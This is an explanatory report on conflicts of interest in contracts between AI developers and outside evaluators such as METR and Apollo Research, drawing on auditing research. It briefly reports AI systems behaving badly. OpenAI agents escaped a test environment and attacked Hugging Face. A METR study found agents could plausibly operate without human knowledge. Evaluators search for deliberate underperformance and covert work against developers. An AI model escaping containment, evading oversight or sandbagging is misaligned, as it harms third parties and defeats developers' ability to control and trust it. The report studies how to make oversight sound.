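# Conflicts of interest in contracts between AI developers and external auditors

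## Who reviews AI developers, and what their contracts cover

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic bring in outside organisations to test their models and check how they manage risk. The developer usually chooses the organisation, decides what its staff may see and keeps some control over what it publishes, and often pays it. Users, investors and governments then treat the findings as independent evidence. A conflict of interest arises when the contract, or other dealings between the two, gives the outside organisation a reason to assess the developer leniently.

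A reviewer is any outside person or organisation that a developer engages to test, audit or advise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that Beth Barnes formed in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce are also nonprofits. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer. Larger businesses have also entered the field, including Faculty, the specialist AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also work with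 the developers.

Auditors are much smaller than the developers they review. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), while the developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### Evaluation, audit and advice

Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave several outside teams early versions to test, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR measured the length of task the model could complete on its own, and SecureBio ran its virology test. Some teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for cases where it underperformed on purpose.

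In an audit, the reviewer checks a developer's claims or conduct against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a leading developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. The nearest real example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data and a private version of the report, which assesses the dangers of Anthropic's own models. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review covered one section of one document, so it was much narrower than the company-wide audits that *Frontier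 AI Auditing* describes.

Advice means recommending what the developer should do. For example, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods over several weeks and suggest improvements. It changed parts of the process, recorded which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

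One engagement can mix these roles. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, agreed in November 2026 to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help debug them, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Calling a test an audit suggests oversight. METR once wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to release a model. Its access was also too limited for an audit.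 With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and did not have the version that OpenAI finally released. METR added that its first priority was the science of evaluation, for which it did not need to be an auditor.

### Conflict of interest, capture and independence

A conflict of interest is an interest that could sway a reviewer's judgment, whether or not it does. Accenture has one because its Faculty staff are to evaluate Anthropic's models while another part of its relationship with Anthropic promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in the two companies' press releases. A conflict can also exist without payment. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access and has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

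A reviewer is captured when its choices of scope, method or conclusion come to serve the developer it reviews. Without lying, it might pick the question it expects to settle in the developer's favour, stop testing a little early, or describe an ambiguous result kindly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might worry after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

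A conflict of interest is often visible in the contract itself. Showing that a reviewer has been captured requires comparing its work with what a disinterested reviewer would have done, and nobody appears to have done this for AI. Evidence on how particular contract terms bias findings therefore has to come from older fields, mainly financial auditing, credit rating and environmental inspection.

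Financial auditors also distinguish independence in fact, meaning judgment free of the client's influence, from independence in appearance, meaning the absence of ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that judgment. Outsiders can check for ties much more easily than they can check a state of mind, so rules tend to focus on ties. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve because anyone who tests an unreleased model needs the developer's permission to access it.

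### The terms of an engagement

There is no standard contract. A typical engagement has to settle nine matters, each of which could affect the result. The last column gives plausible mechanisms for these effects, which researchers have yet to measure in AI contracts.

| Term | What the parties settle | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks or claims the reviewer examines | A developer that sets narrow questions can steer the review away from its weakest point. |
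| Access | Which systems, records and staff the reviewer may consult | A reviewer may miss a problem that shows only in material it never saw. |
| Pay | Who pays, how much and on what conditions | A reviewer that needs the fee may hesitate to upset the client. |
| Timing | When the work starts and how long it lasts | A short test period leaves room for fewer tests, and so for fewer bad results. |
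| Other work | Whether the reviewer may sell the developer other services | A harsh finding could cost the reviewer a consulting contract worth more than the review. |
| Exclusivity | Whether the reviewer may also work for rival developers | A reviewer that may not serve rivals depends more heavily on one client. |
| Confidentiality | What the reviewer must keep secret, and for how long | Secrecy can keep an alarming finding from the people it affects. |
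| Publication | Who decides whether a report appears, and in what form | A reviewer that needs approval to publish may soften its report in advance. |
| Termination | Who may end the engagement, and on what notice | A developer that can end the work at will has a threat it never needs to voice. |

Limits on an auditor's time can also narrow what it assesses. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four, according to a disclosure that NPR reported. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

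NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of terms that Anthropic is developing for outside reviewers. Reviewers in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and may publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-level access. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means that SecureBio is reviewing a company that will later decide whether to improve SecureBio's terms.

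### September to November 2026

These contracts drew little public attention until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and one other researcher investigate. They had six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

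In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take in embedded evaluators, reviewers whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge, which Mowshowitz dates to 12 September. Within days Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. On 29 September executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

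Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. That month, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

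On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, NDTV reported. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. The arrangement largely addresses two of METR's earlier objections to the word "audit", which were its enforced silence and poor access.

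METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, shows how far a developer's right to redact can reach. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring and look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.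 Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Both sides appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The published terms support the critics, because assessors who need clearance to talk to staff do not have an employee's access. Mowshowitz reached the same view in a piece dated 28 November,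 though he called the partners credible and the work valuable. There seems to have been no newer agreement by that date.

### How much is public

Developers usually grant access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out. One reason is that the contracts can make their own terms confidential. In the excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, for example, the definition of confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they are a year older than the embedded assessments, so they may not match what the four assessors signed.

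Company announcements fill some of the gap, but they are one party's summary of the deal, and a heading such as "conflict disclosures" is not an enforceable clause. Reviewers also publish their own policies and disclosures. These deserve more weight where they run against the reviewer's interest, as when METR admits it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers or SecureBio records how little time it had.

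The remaining information comes from press reports. Reuters saw one contract that can bar a reviewer from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's excerpts contain a similar restriction, so that report is well supported. The accounts of the October negotiations are based on unnamed sources and the companies' partial denials.

Outsiders can read actual contract wording for only two of the nine terms in the table, confidentiality and publication. For fees, deadlines, exclusivity and the right to end the work, they rely on what one of the parties has chosen to disclose or what someone has told a reporter.

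## How dependence on a client affects a reviewer's findings

A reviewer that depends on a developer may deliberately soften its findings to avoid losing future work. Its staff may also interpret the evidence in the developer's favour without noticing. Fear of exposure can restrain deliberate softening, but it has less effect on a reviewer that believes its own report. Research on both problems comes mostly from financial auditing, where companies hire and pay the firms that check their accounts.

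### The cost of reporting a problem

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions. This probability is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports what it discovers. For example, if an auditor discovers 80% of problems and reports half of those, it reports 40% of all problems. Better skills and access improve discovery, while dependence on the client mainly reduces reporting. A dependent auditor may also look less hard if it would rather not find a problem.

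DeAngelo traced this dependence to the cost of starting work with a new client. Once an auditor has learned how the client's business and records work, it can do the job more cheaply than a newcomer, and the client would face its own costs if it switched. The auditor can therefore expect a profit in later years, which it would lose if the client left. This profit is the relationship value, which the auditing literature calls client-specific quasi-rent. An early objection was that nobody had shown how much auditors save by knowing a client. AI reviewers have similar start-up work, such as connecting their tests to a developer's systems, but there seem to be no public figures for its cost.

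A simple model shows when honest reporting pays. Suppose that a reviewer has found a serious problem and must choose between an adverse report and a clean one. The choice depends on these quantities:

- F is the fee for the current work.
- V is the relationship value.
- p_clean and p_adverse are the chances that the developer renews the contract after a clean report and after an adverse one.
- q is the chance that a suppressed finding later comes out.
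- L is the reviewer's loss if it does, including legal damages, other clients and reputation.

A reviewer that reports the problem can expect F + p_adverse × V. One that suppresses it can expect F + p_clean × V − q × L. The fee appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when we compare them. Reporting pays at least as well as suppressing when:

**q × L ≥ (p_clean − p_adverse) × V**

The right-hand side is the expected cost of candour, and the left-hand side is the expected cost of hiding the problem.

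Suppose, for illustration, that the relationship is worth $1 million to the reviewer, and that the developer would renew with a probability of 90% after a clean report and 50% after an adverse one. An adverse report then costs the reviewer an expected $400,000, or 40% of $1 million. For reporting a finding to be more profitable than suppressing it, the reviewer's loss on exposure must exceed $4 million if a suppressed finding has a 10% chance of becoming public, or $20 million if the chance is 2%.

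A small organisation may not have that much to lose. If a reviewer's assets and expected earnings are worth $3 million, no penalty can cost it $4 million. Its staff might still report the problem because they think it right or care about their standing in the field. The model leaves out these motives, so it measures the financial pressure on a reviewer but does not predict what the reviewer will do.

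A promise that the fee is "not contingent on results" leaves this pressure in place. In the example, a $100,000 bonus for a clean report would raise the cost of candour from $400,000 to $500,000. Banning the bonus only brings the cost back to $400,000, because the reviewer still wants the next contract. To reduce it further, the parties would have to make renewal depend less on the findings or make the relationship worth less to the reviewer. They could also raise the expected cost of hiding a problem, for instance by using back-checks to make exposure more likely. A holdback that the developer could refuse to release after an adverse report would increase the cost of candour.

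In other industries, reviewers who report unfavourably are less likely to keep their clients. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that vehicle owners were significantly less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that did not report favourably on their cars. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) cites research showing that companies change auditors more often after a going-concern report, which expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. In one study it cites, companies that switched after such a report did not get a more favourable one from the new auditor, but in another, companies whose auditors had been strict about their accounting estimates had some success in finding a more lenient firm. The auditor loses the client's business in either case, so candour can cost it money even when the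 client gains nothing by leaving.

### When reputation outweighs the fee

DeAngelo thought that large audit firms had less reason to give in to a client. A firm with many clients relies little on any one of them, and it risks losing the others if it is caught misreporting. In the condition above, the other clients form part of L. She concluded that the size of an audit firm was a good proxy for its independence and the quality of its audits.

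Reynolds and Francis pointed out that this reasoning doesn't account for how large firms are organised. At each of the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms, the biggest client made up less than 0.2% of the combined sales of the firm's US audit clients. But local offices made the contracts and signed the reports, and an average client made up about 8% of the combined sales of its office's clients. Losing a large client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the local partners, while the whole firm would share the damage from a scandal. If dependence made auditors lenient, the effect should therefore have appeared in local offices.

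They tested this on 6,747 US companies and the 499 offices that audited them in the 1996 financial year. They used sales to estimate how important each client was to the office auditing it, because sales are closely related to audit fees. One test covered 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, of which 224 received going-concern reports. Clients that were large relative to the office were more likely to receive such a report, after allowing for financial health, absolute size and earlier warnings. The result fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

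Another test measured accruals, the accounting entries that separate reported profit from cash received, at 4,952 companies. Managers can use accruals to move profit between years. Relatively large clients had smaller accruals, which suggests that auditors gave their managers less freedom to do this. The statistical evidence for this result was much stronger (p < 0.01). Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study that also found stricter reporting for relatively large clients.

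Reynolds and Francis think auditors were protecting themselves, because a failed audit of a large company attracts more publicity and bigger lawsuits. They calculated that a claim for a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. A larger client therefore raises both V and L, and L may rise faster.

This is good evidence that dependence does not always produce leniency. However, the study compared large clients with small ones and assumed that auditors were objective about the small ones, so it could not have detected leniency towards all clients. It also measured how strict auditors were, without checking whether their reports were correct. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, and sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to inform its debate on whether auditors should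 sell consulting to their clients. Both facts are relevant to a study on auditor independence, though they do not make the results wrong.

Soon afterwards, the collapse of Arthur Andersen, also one of the Big Five, showed that even an enormous potential loss may not deter an auditor from accepting misleading accounts. According to Raji and colleagues, Andersen's fear of losing Enron's audit and consulting fees is widely thought to have contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Andersen then lost its whole business. People in the firm may have thought they were unlikely to be caught, or convinced themselves that the accounts were acceptable.

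### Bias without intent

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that even honest auditors could not be impartial while the companies they audited hired them. They thought most bias was unconscious. Auditors know their clients personally but rarely meet the investors who rely on their reports. Disagreeing with a client causes trouble at once, whereas a lawsuit over a bad audit may come years later or never. Accounting rules also leave enough room for interpretation that an auditor can usually find a respectable reason to agree with the client.

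Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read five difficult cases to which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into it. They then decided whether the company's accounting complied with the rules.

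Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). The gap is modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation, but it appeared even though the auditors had no real client or fee and didn't have to defend their decisions. They were also alert to bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap could reflect extra caution on behalf of the investor.

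The auditors also gave their own figures for the correct accounting. Those working for the company gave figures more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the auditors gave their own figures before judging the company's, to test whether this made them less likely to go along with the company. The order made no significant difference. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that forming an independent view first removes the bias. This matters for reviews such as METR's assessment of Anthropic's risk report, in which the reviewer starts from a case that the developer has already written.

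Moore and colleagues then ran an experiment with 112 members of the public, in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, and each had an agent to advise them. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible, and they earned a $3 bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of accounting and finance professors had given the company.

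The agents could not put their roles aside even in their private valuations of the company, which averaged $17.6 million for sellers' agents and $9.8 million for buyers' agents. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. People who underestimate their own bias this badly cannot correct for it, even when they are paid to be accurate.

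The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, others $3 plus an amount that depended on the sale price, and others $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards as "future business". The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, so agents on a flat fee were biased too. But with only 56 agents divided among three types of pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

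Taking the client's side was enough to change what agents believed, but pay did affect the advice they gave. About half of those on the other two types of pay endorsed the client's figure without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. Two thirds of the changes this last group suggested pushed the figure further in the client's favour.

Another experiment, with 112 new participants, paid every agent $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Closer contact did not significantly increase the bias. More than half of the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only a quarter were.

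These agents had to help one side in a negotiation, a more partisan job than most AI reviewers have, so the results apply most directly to reviewers who also advise a developer or help it with its products. The results also weaken the case for relying on penalties, because a larger penalty L deters reviewers who know they are suppressing a finding, but not those who sincerely think an alarming result is a quirk of the test.

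### Can colleagues counteract the bias?

In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) disputed the claim that auditors cannot be independent. He argued that auditors' ties to their colleagues and profession could counteract their ties to clients. To test this, he had 44 pairs of students play a game in which one acted as a manager and the other as an auditor.

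In each round, the manager chose one of three levels of theft from an investor. The auditor guessed the level, and the guess determined how thorough the audit was. Guessing the lowest level, which King called trust, saved money on the audit but made fraud harder to detect. If the audit missed the fraud, the auditor might have to pay damages. Auditors learned what their managers had done only after the main part of the game.

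In some of King's pairs, the manager could send the auditor messages promising to behave, and could build up a good record in early rounds when honesty cost nothing. King also put some auditors in a group. They worked together on the instructions and knew that the experimenter would tell the others which of them had run up the highest damages.

| Setting | Auditors who chose trust | Managers who chose the highest fraud level |
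|---|---|---|
| Neither messages nor group | 42% | 46% |
| Messages only | 68% | 62% |
| Group only | 31% | 34% |
| Messages and group | 48% | 51% |

Managers' empty promises made auditors much more trusting, and managers took advantage of that trust. Group pressure reversed most of the increase in trust. But when managers could not send messages, group pressure made auditors more suspicious than the managers' behaviour justified, so it did not always make them more accurate.

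King's result shows that social pressure can work in both directions, but it does not refute Moore and colleagues. The auditors in his game received a flat fee, had no future business to win from the manager, and lost money if they trusted a dishonest one. The game therefore tested whether friendly contact makes auditors gullible, whereas Moore and colleagues tested whether taking a client's side changes how people judge evidence. King also had only 11 pairs in each setting. His main statistics count each pair's repeated choices separately, and the results become less significant when each pair counts once.

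METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI resemble King's groups in that their members can check one another's judgement and answer to an organisation with a reputation to protect. But they also work alongside the developer's staff, so friendly contact has far more time to influence them than it had in the experiment. King's findings support placing several people together and having colleagues outside the developer review their work, but they cannot show whether this would be enough over several months.

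*Auditor Independence in Fact*, a review of experiments and of studies using company records, describes the findings in the wider literature as also mixed. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Experiments usually record one person's judgement, while company records show what a firm published after its partners and internal reviewers had discussed it. A firm that fears a lawsuit may correct some of its staff's bias before it publishes a report.

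### Why AI reviewers may be more exposed

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared auditing in nine industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They describe auditors chosen by the company they audit as "lenient for re-selection". They took this assumption from earlier research on auditing and did not measure it in AI reviewers. Still, there are several reasons to expect AI reviewers to face strong pressure to be lenient.

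AI reviewers have few possible clients, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. A reviewer with five equally important clients would get 20% of its income from each. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian auditing standard that suggested an office should not regularly earn more than 15% of its income from one client. A reviewer might also worry that an adverse report on one developer would put off the rest. If each of the five relationships in the illustrative example were worth $1 million, and every developer became 40 percentage points less likely to renew, the report would cost the reviewer an expected $2 million instead of $400,000. But a developer that wants to convince sceptical governments may prefer a reviewer known for being strict, since praise from a lenient one would do little to persuade them.

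The threat of exposure is probably weaker too. Investors can sue an auditor over misleading accounts, but it is unclear who could sue an AI reviewer that played down a dangerous capability. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of the firms that audit broker-dealers, treats reputation and litigation as the two risks that push auditors to do good work. Both risks are lower when the broker-dealer is privately owned, so findings about the auditors of listed companies may not apply there, or to AI reviewers. A suppressed finding could still come out after an accident, or if another reviewer tested the same model. For example, OpenAI gave several teams access to GPT-5, which would have made it riskier for any one of them to hide a problem the others might find.

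Vague standards make both deliberate leniency and unconscious bias easier. Moore and colleagues had to look for cases that accounting rules did not settle, whereas AI reviewers meet such cases all the time. For example, careful people could disagree about METR's judgement that it was plausible Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. Very little ambiguity is needed to produce biased judgements, according to a Management And Accounting Web summary of later work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. Ambiguity also lowers q, because outsiders can rarely prove that a reviewer should have reached a harsher conclusion. Raji and colleagues recommend narrower questions. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law, for example, rather than whether it is biased. Reviewers of dangerous capabilities could similarly agree before testing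 which results would count as a warning.

Developers can also withdraw access. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and transport, and found that all gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information. Third parties examining AI products had much more trouble getting such information. Even an auditor with a contract may see very little. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models.

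For a reviewer such as METR, which takes access from developers but no payment, V is the value of future access, which may matter more to it than a fee. A developer could penalise a candid report without ending the relationship, by offering fewer days of testing or an older version of the model next time. The reviewer might never know whether its report was the reason.

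## Who pays the reviewer

METR and Apollo Research both test OpenAI's models, but METR refuses payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, while Apollo asks the companies it reviews to pay. Neither policy makes a reviewer fully independent, because even a reviewer that takes no money relies on the developer for access and, often, for large amounts of free computing.

### Three payment policies

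According to METR, its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, is also a donor. METR earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

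The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. With that much funding, the old limit would have allowed employees to give almost $6.8 million. Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, so METR could have refused company money and still depended on people with a stake in its findings.

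Apollo Research wants evaluators to earn a living from their work, as reviewers do in older industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients for "fair market value", at least until better ways to fund evaluations develop. Apollo turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

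The ban on separate grants closes a gap that a ban on contingent fees would leave open. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 for an evaluation regardless of the result, then gives the reviewer a $1 million research grant six months later. No contract links the two payments, but the reviewer could guess that a harsh report would make the grant less likely. An investment could create a longer-lasting tie, because the developer would own part of the reviewer.

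A fair market price is harder to define for AI evaluations than for financial audits. Thousands of companies buy financial audits, but only a handful buy evaluations of the most advanced models, so the market price is largely what those few are willing to pay. A fee well above the cost of the work would act as a gift to the reviewer, and one well below it would leave too little money for a thorough job. Outsiders can't check for either problem while the fees remain secret.

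OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. It may pay them directly, give them credits to use its models, or both, and it says that no payment depends on the results. Its reason for paying them, which resembles Apollo's, is that assessors need stable funding if the field is to last. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, but it said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

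### Donations and fees

A reviewer funded by donations can criticise a developer without losing its income. Donations may also make it more afraid to hide a problem. A small reviewer that relies on fees may have too little to lose to fear being caught, but one that attracts donations because people trust it could lose most of its funding in a scandal.

METR's *Updates* reports donor commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay out their commitments over several years. METR plans to spend the money on risk assessments and incident investigations as well as research.

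METR's success in fundraising does not show that donations could support a whole profession. Barnes described hiring as the main constraint on METR's work, and said that fundraising limited hiring to some degree. METR competes for researchers with AI companies, where pay was rising steeply. She wrote this before METR raised the $71 million, which should have eased the problem for METR but not for lesser-known reviewers.

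Donors also pay for work that benefits wealthy companies. Between March and early November 2026, METR listed eight pieces of work on particular developers' models, risk reports or monitoring systems, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. If all six companies that signed the White House accord wanted this much outside review, donors would have to give far more money, while the companies would contribute only access and computing.

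Donors have interests of their own. Someone who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more willing to give again after an alarming report than after a reassuring one, and another donor may own shares in a developer. A bias towards alarm would push in the opposite direction from a developer's fee, but it would not make the reviewer more accurate. METR tries to limit donors' influence by drawing on many of them. According to METR's *Why donate?*, gifts made through its online donation service are unrestricted. But METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how badly losing its largest donor would hurt it.

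Fees avoid some of these problems. A reviewer's income can grow with the number of models it tests, and the company that creates a risk pays to have it checked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Andrew Freedman, whose policy nonprofit campaigns for government-licensed reviewers, warned in the same article that reviewers who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

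Koivula and Tlaie (2025) share this concern in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* and call the current funding of AI assessors brittle. They suggest learning from the TÜV, Germany's network of safety inspectors. After a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Insuring the boilers could give the association an incentive to be strict, because it might have to pay for an accident if it missed a fault. An AI reviewer that charges a flat fee has no comparable financial reason to be strict.

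Reviewers can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year, CNBC reported. That money could let a young company turn down unattractive contracts. But its investors will want a return, and if developers become its main customers, it will face the same pressure as any other reviewer that depends on fees.

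### Free tokens and access

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, but several give METR tokens for free. The practice goes back to METR's early pilots, when companies provided credits for its research, as METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

Whether free tokens count as pay depends on their use. If OpenAI asks METR to test a model, the tokens used in the test are not pay, because they are part of what METR is examining. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several developers gave it free access even when it was not evaluating them. Those tokens are pay in kind, because they save METR money it might otherwise have to spend.

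OpenAI counts credits as compensation, while METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and separately discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR is open about the arrangement, but a reader who saw only "no compensation" could miss a substantial subsidy.

Unlimited credits for Apollo's own research would closely resemble the separate grants that its policy rules out. Credits for a defined assessment are easier to justify. For Apollo's work inside OpenAI, OpenAI has promised "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo would need something like this even if it charged no fee, because it could not test OpenAI's unreleased models on anyone else's computers without OpenAI's permission.

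Suppose a reviewer uses $2 million of free tokens a year, supplied in equal shares by four developers. If one developer stopped supplying them, the reviewer would need $500,000 a year to buy the same amount. A well-funded charity could provide that. But if the developer also withdrew access to its unreleased models and internal records, no donation could replace that access, because the developer does not sell it to the public.

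METR has described how its need for access affects its work. In early 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make such an operation very hard to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need to maintain strong relationships with companies influenced both the design of the study and decisions along the way:

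- Any company could withdraw without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Some of these choices would make sense for any reviewer, such as excluding claims that METR could not defend, whoever they embarrassed. But a reviewer might demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers cannot check whether that happened here. The option to withdraw quietly is more troubling, because a company that expected a bad result could have left the study unnoticed.

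METR took no payment, but by its own account it made concessions to keep companies willing to cooperate. Its account is stronger evidence of this than a critic's suspicion, because METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weakness. METR stands by its conclusions, and the account does not show that its relationships with the companies changed them.

### An unpaid investigation at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no money from OpenAI, but estimated that they used about $400,000 of its credits during their six days on site.

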